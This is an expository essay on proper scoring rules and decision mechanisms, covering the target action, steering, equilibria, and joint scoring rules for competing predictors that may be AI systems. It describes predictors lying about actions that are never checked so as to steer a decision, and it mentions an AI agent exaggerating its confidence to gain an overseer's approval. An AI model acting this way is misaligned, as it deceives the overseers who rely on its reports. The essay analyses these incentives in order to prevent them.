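# Proper scoring rules and the target action: getting honest predictions from competing predictors when the predictions decide what is done

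## Proper scoring rules and conditional predictions

A scoring rule is a formula that gives a probability forecast a numerical score based on what happened. The score can be used as a payment to the forecaster, a mark in a forecasting tournament, or the quantity that a computer model learns to increase. The rule is proper if forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Such rules began in meteorology as a check on weather forecasts, and economists later adopted them to get people to reveal their beliefs. They work well for events that forecasts can't change, such as tomorrow's rain. Problems arise when forecasts are used to choose between actions, because only the forecasts about the chosen action can then be checked.

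In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) describe a company that can invest in either solar or wind energy. It asks an expert how likely each project is to make a profit, and the expert answers two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. If the company trusts these figures, it invests in solar and later sees a profit or a loss. It never learns what wind would have returned, so the expert's fee cannot depend on that. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, impose the same limit in their version, where a firm facing a major strategic decision hires a consultant.

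Here the company is the decision maker and the expert is the predictor, which may be a person or an AI system. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has AI systems in mind, because one proposal for using very capable ones safely is to have them make predictions while people take the actions.

### How a score can reward honesty

It helps to set the decision aside at first and take a single event that the forecast cannot influence. An outcome is one item on a list of things that could happen, drawn up so that exactly one of them will: profit or loss, say. A probability distribution gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Let q be the distribution the predictor believes, p the one it reports, and S(p, o) the score it receives if outcome o occurs. The predictor does not yet know which outcome will occur, so it can only judge a report by the expected score,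 which is the average of the possible scores weighted by how likely the predictor thinks each outcome is:

S(p, q) = Σ q(o) S(p, o), summed over all outcomes o.

A rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q, which makes honesty the single best report. Paying an expert five dollars whatever happens is proper, as Chen and colleagues point out, but it gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

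According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, in 1950, and McCarthy first clearly stated the modern definition of a proper scoring rule in 1956. Brier proposed the quadratic rule, which scores a forecast of a yes-or-no event as minus the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The other classic rule is the logarithmic rule, which Good published in 1952. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus scores its users by the logarithmic rule, and Good Judgment Open uses Brier's.

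(Much of the recent literature flips the sign and treats the score as a penalty to keep low. Here a higher score is always better.)

Suppose a predictor believes that a project has a 0.7 chance of success. The table gives the expected score of four possible reports under the two classic rules and under a third rule, whose score is the probability the report placed on the actual outcome.

| Reported chance of success | Logarithmic | Quadratic (squared error) | Probability placed on the outcome |
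|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | −0.611 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | −∞ | −0.30 | 0.70 |

The expected logarithmic score of an honest report, for instance, is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611. Under both classic rules the honest report has the highest expected score, and this holds for any belief, not just 0.7. For a report p and a belief q, the expected quadratic score equals −(p − q)² − q(1 − q). The predictor has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only if p = q. Reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.2², or 0.04, from −0.21 to −0.25. For the logarithmic rule, the slope of the expected score as the report rises is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is positive when the report is below the belief and negative when it is above, so the predictor gains by moving toward its belief from either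 side.

The third rule fails, although it seems the most natural way to reward accuracy. An honest report earns 0.58 and a report of complete certainty earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it the linear score and show that it has the same defect for continuous quantities such as temperature, where it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they think most likely. They also describe a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It pays 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely occurs and 0 otherwise. With a belief of 0.7, every report above 0.5 has the same expected score, 0.7, so the predictor loses nothing by exaggerating.

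Honest reporting gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule, but these rules can rank two mistaken forecasts differently. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who says 1.0 has an expected score of −0.10, which is better than the −0.18 of one who says 0.6. Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster who says 1.0 does worse, with an expected score of minus infinity, because they gave zero probability to an outcome that has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Chen and colleagues leave the logarithmic rule out of their formal treatment because of that infinite value.

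With more than two outcomes, Brier's rule becomes 2p(o) − Σp² − 1, where the sum is over the squares of all reported probabilities. Some authors drop the 1. For a yes-or-no event, the formula gives twice the squared-error figures in the table because it counts the gap once for each outcome. These differences don't affect what a forecaster should report. Waghmare and Ziegel note that honesty stays optimal if one multiplies a scoring rule by a positive constant or adds any amount that depends only on the outcome. But adding such an amount is safe only if the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, so honesty is no longer guaranteed to stay optimal once predictions guide a decision.

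### Proper rules and convex curves

These examples follow a general recipe, which is easiest to see in a plot. Under the quadratic rule, a predictor who reports 0.7 but believes the probability of success is q has an expected score of q times the score after success plus (1 − q) times the score after failure. Plotted against q, this is a straight line from −0.49 at q = 0 to −0.09 at q = 1. Every other report has its own straight line. A predictor with belief q does best to choose the report whose line is highest at q, and the rule is proper if that is always the honest report.

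Let G(q) = S(q, q) be the expected score from reporting honestly. If the rule is proper, the curve G is the upper edge of the set of lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that a straight segment joining two of its points never passes below it. Each report's line touches G at that report and never rises above it, so the line is a tangent to G.

The argument also runs backwards. Draw any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1, take the tangent at p, and read off its height at the two ends. Those heights are the scores of a proper rule:

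S(p, success) = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

S(p, failure) = G(p) − pG′(p)

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. Putting in G(p) = −p(1 − p), whose slope is 2p − 1, gives −(1 − p)² and −p², which is the quadratic rule again. If the curve has a corner, several lines pass through that point without crossing above the curve, and any of them will do (each one's slope is a subgradient, in the language of the theorem). If the curve has a straight stretch, all the beliefs along it share one tangent and the predictor has no reason to distinguish between them. A strictly convex curve has no straight stretches, and strictly convex curves are the ones that produce strictly proper rules.

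With more outcomes, flat planes take the place of the lines and a bowl takes the place of the curve. McCarthy and, in 1971, Savage characterised proper rules in this way for finite lists of outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a version for general probability spaces that has room for the infinite penalties of the logarithmic rule. Their theorem says that every proper rule for a finite list of outcomes comes from some convex function G, and that every such function yields a proper rule. The score when outcome i occurs is

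S(p, i) = G(p) + G′ᵢ(p) − Σ pⱼ G′ⱼ(p), summed over all outcomes j.

Here G′(p) is a list of slopes, one for each outcome, and G′ᵢ(p) is the entry for outcome i. Strictly convex functions again give the strictly proper rules. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, showed that the same geometry applies to much of auction and mechanism design, where the private information is what a buyer would pay instead of what a forecaster believes.

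The linear score shows why each report's line must be tangent to the honest curve, even when that curve is convex, as q² + (1 − q)² is here. At q = 0.7 the curve has slope 0.8, but the line for the report 0.7 has slope 0.4, so the line cuts through the curve. The top edge of the bundle of lines is a V, the larger of q and 1 − q. At q = 0.7, a predictor expects a score of 0.58 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from exaggerating its report to 1.

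### Certain outcomes pay better

A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the outcomes, along with their reported probabilities, leaves the score unchanged. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are both symmetric, so a predictor who gives 0.9 to success and sees success earns the same score as one who gives 0.9 to failure and sees failure. Symmetric rules suit a decision maker who cannot easily put a value on every possible outcome, because the rules do not depend on which outcomes are good. Hudson insists on symmetry for this reason, since fully specifying what people want is a notoriously hard part of building safe AI. For ordinary forecasting, Gneiting and Raftery cite Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward skill appropriately.

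For a yes-or-no event, the honest curve G of a symmetric strictly proper rule is strictly convex and symmetric around 0.5, so it is lowest at 0.5 and rises towards both ends. Most of the later difficulties depend on this shape. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest predictor expects a score of −0.693 if the true chance of success is 0.5, −0.562 if it is 0.75 and −0.325 if it is 0.9. Under the quadratic rule, the expected scores are −0.25, −0.1875 and −0.09. The predictor knows and reports the exact probability in every case, so these differences reflect how easy the event is to predict, not the predictor's skill.

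Being confident of failure earns the same expected score as being equally confident of success, so a project with a 0.1 chance of success also yields −0.325. In the energy case, the honest predictor would expect −0.637 from solar, which has a two-thirds chance of profit, and −0.673 from wind, so the better investment happens to have the higher expected score. If the chance of profit from wind fell to one in ten, wind would be a very bad investment, but its expected score would rise to −0.325. A lone predictor whose answers influence the company's choice would then have a reason to steer it towards wind.

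The effect can grow with the number of possible outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer compute that under the quadratic rule without the constant, an honest expert expects a score of 1 when the outcome is certain and 1/m when m outcomes are equally likely. When the rule is symmetric and the event is yes-or-no, more extreme true distributions give higher expected scores. Hudson claims this for all strictly proper rules, which is too strong. For example, the logarithmic rule stays strictly proper if it adds a bonus of 1 for success, but an honest predictor then expects −0.193 when the true chance of success is 0.5 and a lower score, −0.225, when it is 0.1.

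With three or more outcomes, it can also depend on the scoring rule which of two distributions counts as "more extreme". If one distribution is an average of reordered copies of another, as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), every symmetric strictly proper rule gives an honest predictor a higher expected score for the more lopsided one. For other pairs, the order can vary. The logarithmic rule gives a higher expected score for (0.5, 0.5, 0) than for (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), −0.693 against −0.819, while the quadratic rule gives a lower one, 0.50 against 0.535. Which distributions a predictor prefers therefore depends partly on the decision maker's choice of rule, although under any symmetric strictly proper rule a certain outcome has a higher expected score than any uncertain distribution.

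Weather forecasters have long known about a milder form of this problem. Gneiting and Raftery explain that comparing scores across different places or seasons can make a forecaster look skilled when the climate was just easy to predict. Forecasters usually correct for this with a skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a reference, such as the long-run average for the date, as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although the gain from misreporting a forecast becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

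### Predictions for each action

A conditional prediction is a distribution over outcomes given that the decision maker takes a particular action. In the energy case, the company asks for a table of two conditional predictions, with one row for solar and one for wind. The predictor reports the whole table before the company chooses a project.

A decision rule turns the reported table into a choice. It may select a single action, or it may assign each action a probability and draw one at random. The most obvious rule is to take the action whose reported distribution the decision maker likes best. Hudson calls this the max rule, a name taken from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. Under this rule, the company would choose the project with the higher reported chance of profit. In general, the decision maker needs only a consistent ranking of distributions, which doesn't have to come from a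 formula. A cautious firm might rank a modest but safe return above a higher average return with some risk of bankruptcy. If every row is accurate, the max rule selects the target action, which is the one the decision maker would choose knowing the true distributions.

The obvious way to score such a table is to wait for the outcome, apply a strictly proper rule to the row for the action taken and ignore the other rows. This works in many settings. Suppose a forecaster states the evening before how likely rain is if the wind turns west and how likely if it turns east, and the score depends only on the row for the wind that occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that covers this case. It shows that the expected score is best when the conditional distribution is correct for every condition that has a chance of arising. Statisticians rely on the same fact whenever they fit a model that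 predicts one quantity from another.

The wind does not depend on the forecast, but under the max rule the predictor can change which row counts, because that depends on what it wrote in all of them. The weather forecaster could also assume that any row might count. Here, a row for an action that the company will certainly not take has no effect on the score, so the predictor loses nothing by filling it in carelessly. Strict properness guarantees only that, once the action is fixed, an honest row is the best one to have submitted for it.

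### Best responses and equilibrium

All of this assumes that predictors want only to maximise their expected score. According to Chen and colleagues, this means that the expert is risk-neutral, does not care which action the decision maker takes, and already holds its beliefs without having to pay for research. Risk aversion is the easiest departure from these conditions to correct, at least in theory. If an expert values each extra unit of money less the more it has, the decision maker can convert scores into payments whose value to the expert is proportional to the score. For a trained AI model, maximising the expected score is an idealisation, since training pushes the model towards higher scores but does not guarantee that it reaches the maximum.

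When several predictors report at once and each one's score may depend on the others' reports, its best report can depend on them too. A best response is a report that maximizes a predictor's expected score, given the other reports. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which each is a best response to the others. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, introduced this idea and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

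In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) describe an equilibrium as a set of strategies that no player would want to reconsider if all the players announced theirs simultaneously. They also describe equilibrium as a requirement on advice, which applies here because a decision maker who tells every predictor to report honestly is giving advice. Unless honest reporting is an equilibrium, at least one predictor would do better by ignoring that advice. The National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new American doctors to hospitals, uses a procedure that Roth helped to design so that applicants can safely list their true preferences. Equilibrium is less dependable as a forecast of behaviour. Holt and Roth report that laboratory subjects quickly reach it in some games but persistently stay away from it in others.

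In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always cancel. Two forecasters who bet ten dollars against each other on whether it will rain tomorrow are playing one, since whatever one wins the other loses. Nash observed that in a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, which isn't always true in other games.

A game can have many equilibria, and some may be useless to the person who set it up. If the company pays each of several experts a flat five dollars, honest reporting is an equilibrium, because no expert can gain by lying. But every other set of reports is also an equilibrium, including one in which all the experts praise the worse project. A designer who wants to rely on the answers has to know what happens in every equilibrium.

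## The target action and the standards a mechanism must meet

To tell a useful equilibrium from a useless one, the designer must first say which action the decision maker ought to end up taking. Hudson calls it a*, the target action. Let q now be a table of the true distributions for all the actions, and let q(a) be its row for action a. If the sign ≻ stands for the decision maker's strict preference, a* is the action for which

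q(a*) ≻ q(a) for every other available action a.

In the energy case, if the expert's figures are correct and the company wants the best chance of a profit, a* is solar.

The target action a* is a benchmark for the mechanism's designer. The designer supposes that the truth is some table q, works out what the predictors would report in equilibrium, and checks whether the decision maker would then take a*. A mechanism passes if this holds for every possible q. The decision maker does not know a*, which is why it needs predictors, and a* does not appear in the formula for their scores. A company using the mechanism just reads the reports and follows its decision rule.

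The company also cannot check afterwards from the outcome whether it took a*, because a* depends on the actions' distributions over outcomes. If solar is the target action and has a two-thirds chance of profit, it is still the target the one time in three that it loses money.

### One table, two targets

The target action depends on both the facts and what the decision maker wants. Suppose everyone agrees on the following table for two actions, X and Y.

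| Action | Good result | Middling result | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Y | 50% | 49% | 1% |

A young firm with little to lose values a good result at 1, a middling one at 0 and a disaster at −1. Its average value is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.50 for X and 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49 for Y, so its target is X. A water utility values a disaster at −10 and the other results as the firm does. Its average value is −0.40 for X and 0.40 for Y, so its target is Y. The target changes from X to Y when a disaster is about 1.1 times as bad as a good result is good. Both organizations could put the question to the same predictors, receive the same honest table and pay by the same symmetric scoring rule, because their values matter only when they use the table to choose an action.

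Hudson defines a consistent ranking of distributions as one that is complete, so that the decision maker can compare any two distributions, and transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. A regulator who always minimises the chance of disaster, and considers good results only to break ties, meets both conditions and would choose Y. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity and has no a* among the three.

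A health minister with one hospital to build might think it fairer to draw lots between two regions than to pick one. Chen and colleagues allow for this by letting the decision maker's best choice be a set of probabilities for taking each action. They show that for a broad class of preferences, one action is always at least as good as any mixture. That class includes the preferences of anyone who maximises an average value, but not the minister's. Hudson's a* is always a single action, so to cover the minister's case, drawing lots would have to be listed as an action of its own.

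### Ties, lists and fixed facts

If solar and wind had identical distributions, neither would beat the other and a* would not exist. Hudson avoids this by assuming that the decision maker can break ties, for example by taking whichever action comes first on the list. The tie-breaker must depend on the actions themselves, because a preference between distributions cannot separate two actions with the same distribution. An earlier version of the mechanism, from 2023, instead used a set A* of equally good actions. That version succeeded if the decision maker took any member of A* and the predictors told the truth about the action taken. Assuming strict preferences shortens the statements and proofs, and Hudson describes the assumption as convenient but not crucial.

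The target is also only the best action on the list. If a hydroelectric project with a 0.8 chance of profit were available but the company forgot to ask about it, a perfect mechanism would still lead to solar. If every listed project is bad and "invest in nothing" is missing, a* is the least bad project. A vague entry such as "invest in solar" is another problem, because it could mean any of a hundred sites and so leaves part of the choice open.

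Finally, the definition assumes that the predictors' reports do not change the rows of q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this property forecast-invariance. It holds if a forecast affects the outcome only by changing which action someone takes. They prove that, if one knows only which variables can influence which, this is the only case in which a correct forecast is sure to exist. If a pessimistic report about solar could itself drive away solar customers, the row for solar would depend on the report, and there might be no single a* to aim for.

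### Honesty about every action

The most demanding standard comes from ordinary forecasting. For a single predictor, Chen and colleagues call a scoring rule and a decision rule strictly proper together if the honest table has a higher expected score than any other. Hudson's version for several predictors requires exactly one equilibrium, in which they all report every row honestly.

A decision maker who always takes the action that looks best can't hold a single predictor to this standard. An example based on an argument by Chen and colleagues shows why. The company might hire either of two experts, Ann or Ben. Both believe that solar has a two-thirds chance of profit, but Ann puts wind at two fifths and Ben puts it at one fifth. Whichever expert's table the company receives, it invests in solar. Since Ann and Ben agree about solar, they expect the same score from any given table. If one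 table has a higher expected score than the other, the expert with the lower-scoring table does better by submitting the other's. If the two scores are equal, neither expert loses anything by submitting the other's table. No scoring rule can therefore give both of them a strict reason to be honest, however it uses the row for wind.

Strict properness is possible if every action has some chance of being taken, but it constrains only the reports, so the company may learn the whole truth and still, by bad luck, make the worst investment. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson's informal account of the same work, also requires that the decision maker take a* in the only equilibrium. A mechanism with several predictors can meet even this standard if the decision maker seeks out actions on which their reports differ, but a little noise in the reports can then lead to an arbitrarily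 bad choice.

### Honesty where it can be checked

Othman and Sandholm used a weaker standard in their 2010 paper, which considered one predictor, two outcomes (good and bad), and a decision maker who follows the max rule. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper in this setting if it gives the predictor an incentive to get the decision maker to take the action the predictor believes is most likely to turn out well, and to report accurately on that action. The standard is called "quasi" because the predictor's reports on the other actions may be wrong.

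The demand on the choice is needed because a report can be accurate about the action taken and still lead to the wrong action. Suppose that wind has only a one-in-ten chance of profit, and a predictor reports this correctly but falsely claims that solar's chance is one in twenty. The company invests in wind and passes over solar, the better project. Boeken and colleagues call this report observationally correct, because it is accurate for every action that the decision maker might take after reading it. It is not counterfactually correct, because it is false about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Boeken and colleagues note that earlier papers merged the question of whether a score rewards correct forecasts with the question of whether it serves the decision maker's interests, and they recommend separating the two. Quasi-strict properness also merges them, but choosing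 an action requires both.

Othman and Sandholm constructed quasi-strictly proper rules for one predictor. When the decision maker uses the max rule, no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper, so such rules have to treat the good and bad outcomes differently. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, lists Hudson's joint scores among several ways around this limit, along with random choice and payments that compensate the predictor, and treats them as interchangeable. That is reasonable for Della Penna's aim of stopping paid advisers from influencing the evidence that determines their pay. But the methods aren't interchangeable if the aim is to take a* every time, because a decision maker who chooses at random will sometimes miss it.

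### The standard for several predictors

With several predictors the standard has to refer to equilibria, and here Hudson's papers contain a slip. Let p be the reports of all the predictors, pᵢ the table from predictor i, and p₋ᵢ the tables from the rest. D(p) is the action that the decision rule selects, and Sᵢ(a, p, q) is predictor i's expected score if the decision maker takes action a. The reports p form an equilibrium if no predictor i has an alternative table p′ᵢ such that

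Sᵢ(D(p′ᵢ, p₋ᵢ), (p′ᵢ, p₋ᵢ), q) > Sᵢ(D(p), p, q).

Both the 2024 preprint and the 2025 conference paper have ≥ in place of >. Read literally, the definition would then rule out all equilibria, because a predictor can always "switch" to the table it has already submitted and do equally well. Excluding that switch would not help much, since a predictor also does equally well after changing a row that affects neither the choice nor the score. The papers also describe p′ᵢ as a single distribution, but it has to be a table with a row for every action. Neither error affects the results, because the definitions that build on this one use >.

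In the preprint, Hudson extends quasi-strict properness to several predictors. The extended standard requires that honest reporting by everyone be an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker take a* and all the predictors report honestly on it. For the other actions, honest predictions only have to score as well as dishonest ones.

This definition places almost no limits on how the score treats reports that never occur in equilibrium. As Hudson points out in *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a designer could make a score treat those reports strangely and still meet the standard. Suppose that two predictors each receive their own quadratic score minus the other's. The decision maker also subtracts 0.01 from a predictor's score for giving the chosen project exactly a 0.7 chance of success when the other says exactly 0.4. If the true chance is 0.7 and the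 other predictor says 0.4, an honest report scores 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, while a report of 0.71 scores 0.0899, so the honest report is no longer the best one.

Yet this pair of reports never occurs in equilibrium. Either predictor could guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other's whole table, and with the fine the two scores add up to −0.01, so at least one predictor would do better by copying. With a suitable decision rule, the altered score therefore still meets the preprint's standard, although it is not zero-sum. This undermines the preprint's theorem that only zero-sum scores can meet that standard.

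In response, the 2025 paper defines "jointly quasi-strictly proper" scores. Honest reporting must still be an equilibrium, and the decision maker must still take a* in every equilibrium. The score must also meet a condition on all possible reports, whether or not they form an equilibrium. The condition applies when one predictor replaces a single row of its table with the truth while the action taken stays fixed at a. If that row is the one for a and was wrong, the predictor's expected score must rise. If the row is for another action, the score must not fall. The altered score fails this condition because correcting 0.71 to 0.7 lowers the predictor's score from 0.0899 to 0.08.

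The preprint's definition handled two incentives to misreport together, and the new definition separates them by holding the action fixed. The new test rules out any gain from misdescribing an action that the decision maker will take anyway, and the requirement about a* deals with attempts to change the choice. The new definition no longer includes a separate statement that predictors tell the truth about a* in every equilibrium, but Hudson's proof for the optimistic-max rule, which evaluates each action by the most favourable report on it, also establishes this.

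The strict demand covers only the action taken because the other rows do not affect the score. A company that only wants to pick the right project can accept errors in those rows. But if it also wants to know how close wind came to being chosen, perhaps because it plans a second investment next year, it cannot rely on the row for wind.

### What the predictors are assumed to know

All these definitions for several predictors assume that every predictor knows q, the correct probabilities for every action, though not what will actually happen. The equilibrium analysis also requires that each predictor can anticipate the others' reports. Because they all know q, honest predictors submit the same table, so if any reports differ, at least one is false. Real experts with different information would disagree even when honest, so an honest report from one would no longer be a reliable check on another.

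For AI systems, Hudson suggests approximating the assumption with copies of one model, which would have the same beliefs. Each copy would have to treat its own report as the only one it controls. If a copy expected the other copy to match every change it made, it would expect their scores to cancel out no matter what it reported, and would have no reason to be honest. Hudson regards ensuring that a model reasons in the required way as an open problem.

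The predictors may also agree and be wrong. Suppose they all believe that solar has a 0.3 chance of profit and wind 0.4, when solar's true chance is two thirds. Each predictor calculates its expected score from the shared belief, so the definitions and proofs still hold with that belief in place of q. In equilibrium the company invests in wind, which is the target action under the shared belief but not under the true chances. The mistake does not lower the predictors' scores under a joint zero-sum score, because identical reports earn zero whatever happens. The company sees only how wind turns out, so it never learns that it was wrong about solar.

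Chen and colleagues build this limit into their definition of the best choice, which is the one the decision maker would prefer if they had the expert's information. Hudson's a* is best read the same way. A mechanism that always selects a* gives the decision maker the full benefit of what the predictors know, but it cannot correct an error they all share.

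## Why one predictor scored for accuracy steers the decision

A single predictor who knows the truth may still lead the decision maker to the wrong action. Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed this with a small example. Each of two actions either succeeds or fails. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25, so a* is action 1. The decision maker follows the max rule and applies the logarithmic rule to the row for the action it takes.

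If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes action 1 and the expected score is 0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.693. Now suppose the predictor reports 0.2 for action 1 and keeps the honest 0.25 for action 2. Action 2 looks better, so the decision maker takes it, and the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562. The lie raises the predictor's expected score by 0.131 and halves the decision maker's chance of success. Nobody ever tests the figure of 0.2, because the decision maker doesn't take action 1. (Othman and Sandholm print the two scores as 0.70 and 0.756 because they use base-10 logarithms and add 1, which leaves the order the same.)

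| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.25 (honest) | 1 | −0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 (honest) | 2 | −0.562 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.6 | 2 | −0.815 |
| 0.26 | 0.25 (honest) | 1 | −0.824 |

The last two rows of the table show lies that don't raise the predictor's expected score. Overrating action 2 also gets the decision maker to take it, but the predictor is then scored on its false 0.6. If the predictor underrates action 1 only slightly, that action remains the favourite, and the predictor is scored on its false 0.26. The lie that does raise the expected score is about the action the decision maker rejects, so it is never checked against an outcome.

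The quadratic rule has the same flaw. Boeken and colleagues calculate that the lie raises the expected score from −0.25 to about −0.19. They also describe a traffic forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends all the drivers to Route B, where the forecast turns out to be right.

### When steering pays

Under a symmetric strictly proper rule, the predictor prefers the action whose chance of success is further from 0.5. With two actions, steering therefore raises the predictor's expected score exactly when the two chances add up to less than 1. In the energy case they add up to slightly more than 1 (two thirds plus two fifths), so honesty happened to give the higher expected score.

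With a longer list of actions, the one furthest from 0.5 is always either the best or the worst. Suppose three projects have chances of success of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1. The predictor does best by reporting 0.1 truthfully and reporting 0.05 for the other two, so the decision maker chooses the worst project.

The problem remains even if the expert is asked about fewer actions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the expert recommends one action and predicts only its outcome. If the best action has several equally likely outcomes and another action is certain to turn out badly, an expert paid by the quadratic rule recommends the bad action.

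A predictor that knows how the decision maker will interpret its reports can steer the decision, even if the decision maker understands these incentives. Reports of 0.2 and 0.25 suggest that action 1 is better, since the predictor has steered the decision away from it. But if the decision maker responds by always taking the action with the lower report, the predictor can submit the honest table, and the decision maker again takes action 2.

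A lie is easier to correct for when it can be checked against the outcome. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports how likely its own proposed action is to succeed. A strictly proper rule scores the report, and an overseer uses it to decide whether to let the agent act. The agent exaggerates to get approval, but exaggerating lowers its score by a predictable amount, so the overseer can compensate by requiring a higher reported probability.

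### No deterministic choice can reward honesty about every action

The example of Ann and Ben, who disagreed only about wind, showed that the max rule cannot give a single predictor a strict reason to be honest about every action. Othman and Sandholm proved this for all deterministic decision rules, meaning rules that always pick the same action when given the same table. A counting argument shows why there are no exceptions, even among very strange rules.

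Suppose there are two actions, and the predictor may give each a chance of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. It can then submit nine different tables. Each table determines which action the decision maker takes and what chance is given to that action. Two actions and three chances allow only six such combinations, so at least two of the nine tables, P and Q, must share one. P and Q lead to the same action and give it the same chance, so they differ only on the action that the decision maker does not take.

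A predictor who believes P and one who believes Q are in the same position as Ann and Ben, so no scoring rule can give both a strict incentive to be honest.

Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (2011) extends Othman and Sandholm's theorem to some random choices. No scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision maker gives an action zero probability and the predictor can change its prediction for that action without affecting the probabilities of choosing the other actions. The paper leaves open the case where every such change affects those probabilities. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) overstates Othman and Sandholm's theorem by describing it as ruling out every strictly proper combination of scoring rule and decision rule, when it covers only deterministic choice.

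### Why no symmetric rule works with the max rule

When the decision maker uses the max rule, no symmetric scoring rule can be even quasi-strictly proper, a condition that lets the predictor be wrong about rejected actions. The proof compares the scores an honest predictor gets under different actions.

Let T(p) be an honest predictor's expected score when the decision maker takes an action whose chance of success is p. This score can't depend on the rows for the other actions. Suppose two tables led to the same action and gave it the same chance of success, but one gave an honest predictor a higher expected score. A predictor who believed the lower-scoring table would then submit the higher-scoring one.

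Suppose that action 1 succeeds with probability p and action 2 with a lower probability r. An honest predictor expects a score of T(p). If it instead reports r truthfully for action 2 but something below r for action 1, action 2 is chosen and it expects T(r). Honesty is strictly better for the predictor only if T(p) > T(r). Since p and r could be any two probabilities with p > r, T must be strictly increasing over the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1.

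A symmetric rule makes this impossible, because its honest curve is symmetric around 0.5, so T(p) = T(1 − p). For example, T(0.75) has to be greater than T(0.25), but symmetry makes them equal. The proof doesn't depend on logarithms or squares, so a different symmetric formula would not help. The same argument works with more than two outcomes. If we take any distribution and swap the probabilities of a good outcome and a bad one, the decision maker prefers one version to the other, but a symmetric rule gives an honest predictor the same expected score for both.

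Chen and Kash define quasi-strict properness slightly differently. An honest table must score at least as well as any other, and strictly better than any table that is wrong about an action the decision maker might take after reading that table. Their definition allows a flat T, but a symmetric rule with a flat T would give every report the same score, so the predictor would have no reason to be accurate. Their definition also corrects a problem with ties in Othman and Sandholm's original. If both actions have a chance of 0.5 and the predictor reports 0.4 for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2 and loses nothing, but the original definition counted this error as a failure.

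The theorem applies when the chances of success can take any value. Between 0.5 and 1, T increases under the logarithmic and quadratic rules, so a company that knew in advance that all its projects were more likely to succeed than fail could use either scoring rule safely with the max rule. Under Chen and Kash's general construction, the decision rule that suits the quadratic score is to always take the action whose chance of success is furthest from 0.5, which few decision makers would want to do.

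### Where the decision switches

Decision rules other than the max rule have similar limits. Suppose wind costs more to build than solar, so the company chooses wind only if its reported chance is at least ten points higher. If solar's true chance is 0.5 and wind's is 0.59, an honest predictor leads the company to choose solar and expects a logarithmic score of −0.693. If the predictor instead lowers its report for solar to 0.48, the company chooses wind and the predictor expects a higher score, −0.677.

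The predictor can exploit this because it isn't indifferent between the two investments at the point where the company's choice switches. When solar has a chance of 0.5 and wind 0.6, both must give an honest predictor the same expected score. Otherwise, a predictor whose true estimates were just on the less rewarding side of the switch would misreport slightly to change the company's choice. If one increasing curve T applies to every action, expected scores are equal only when the chances are equal. Othman and Sandholm therefore concluded that the decision may switch only between actions with equal reported chances. Chen and Kash let the score depend on which action the decision maker takes, so solar and wind can have separate curves, with solar's expected score at 0.5 equal to wind's at 0.6.

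The choice between two actions must also not depend on reports about a third that the decision maker doesn't take, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the company switches from solar to wind whenever the predictor gives a hydroelectric dam a chance above 0.3, but never builds the dam. The predictor could then choose between solar and wind by changing a number that nobody will check. To remove the incentive to do this, solar and wind would need equal expected scores at every pair of chances where it works. Over any range of chances, that would make the curve flat and leave no reward for accuracy.

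### Which assumptions the impossibility needs

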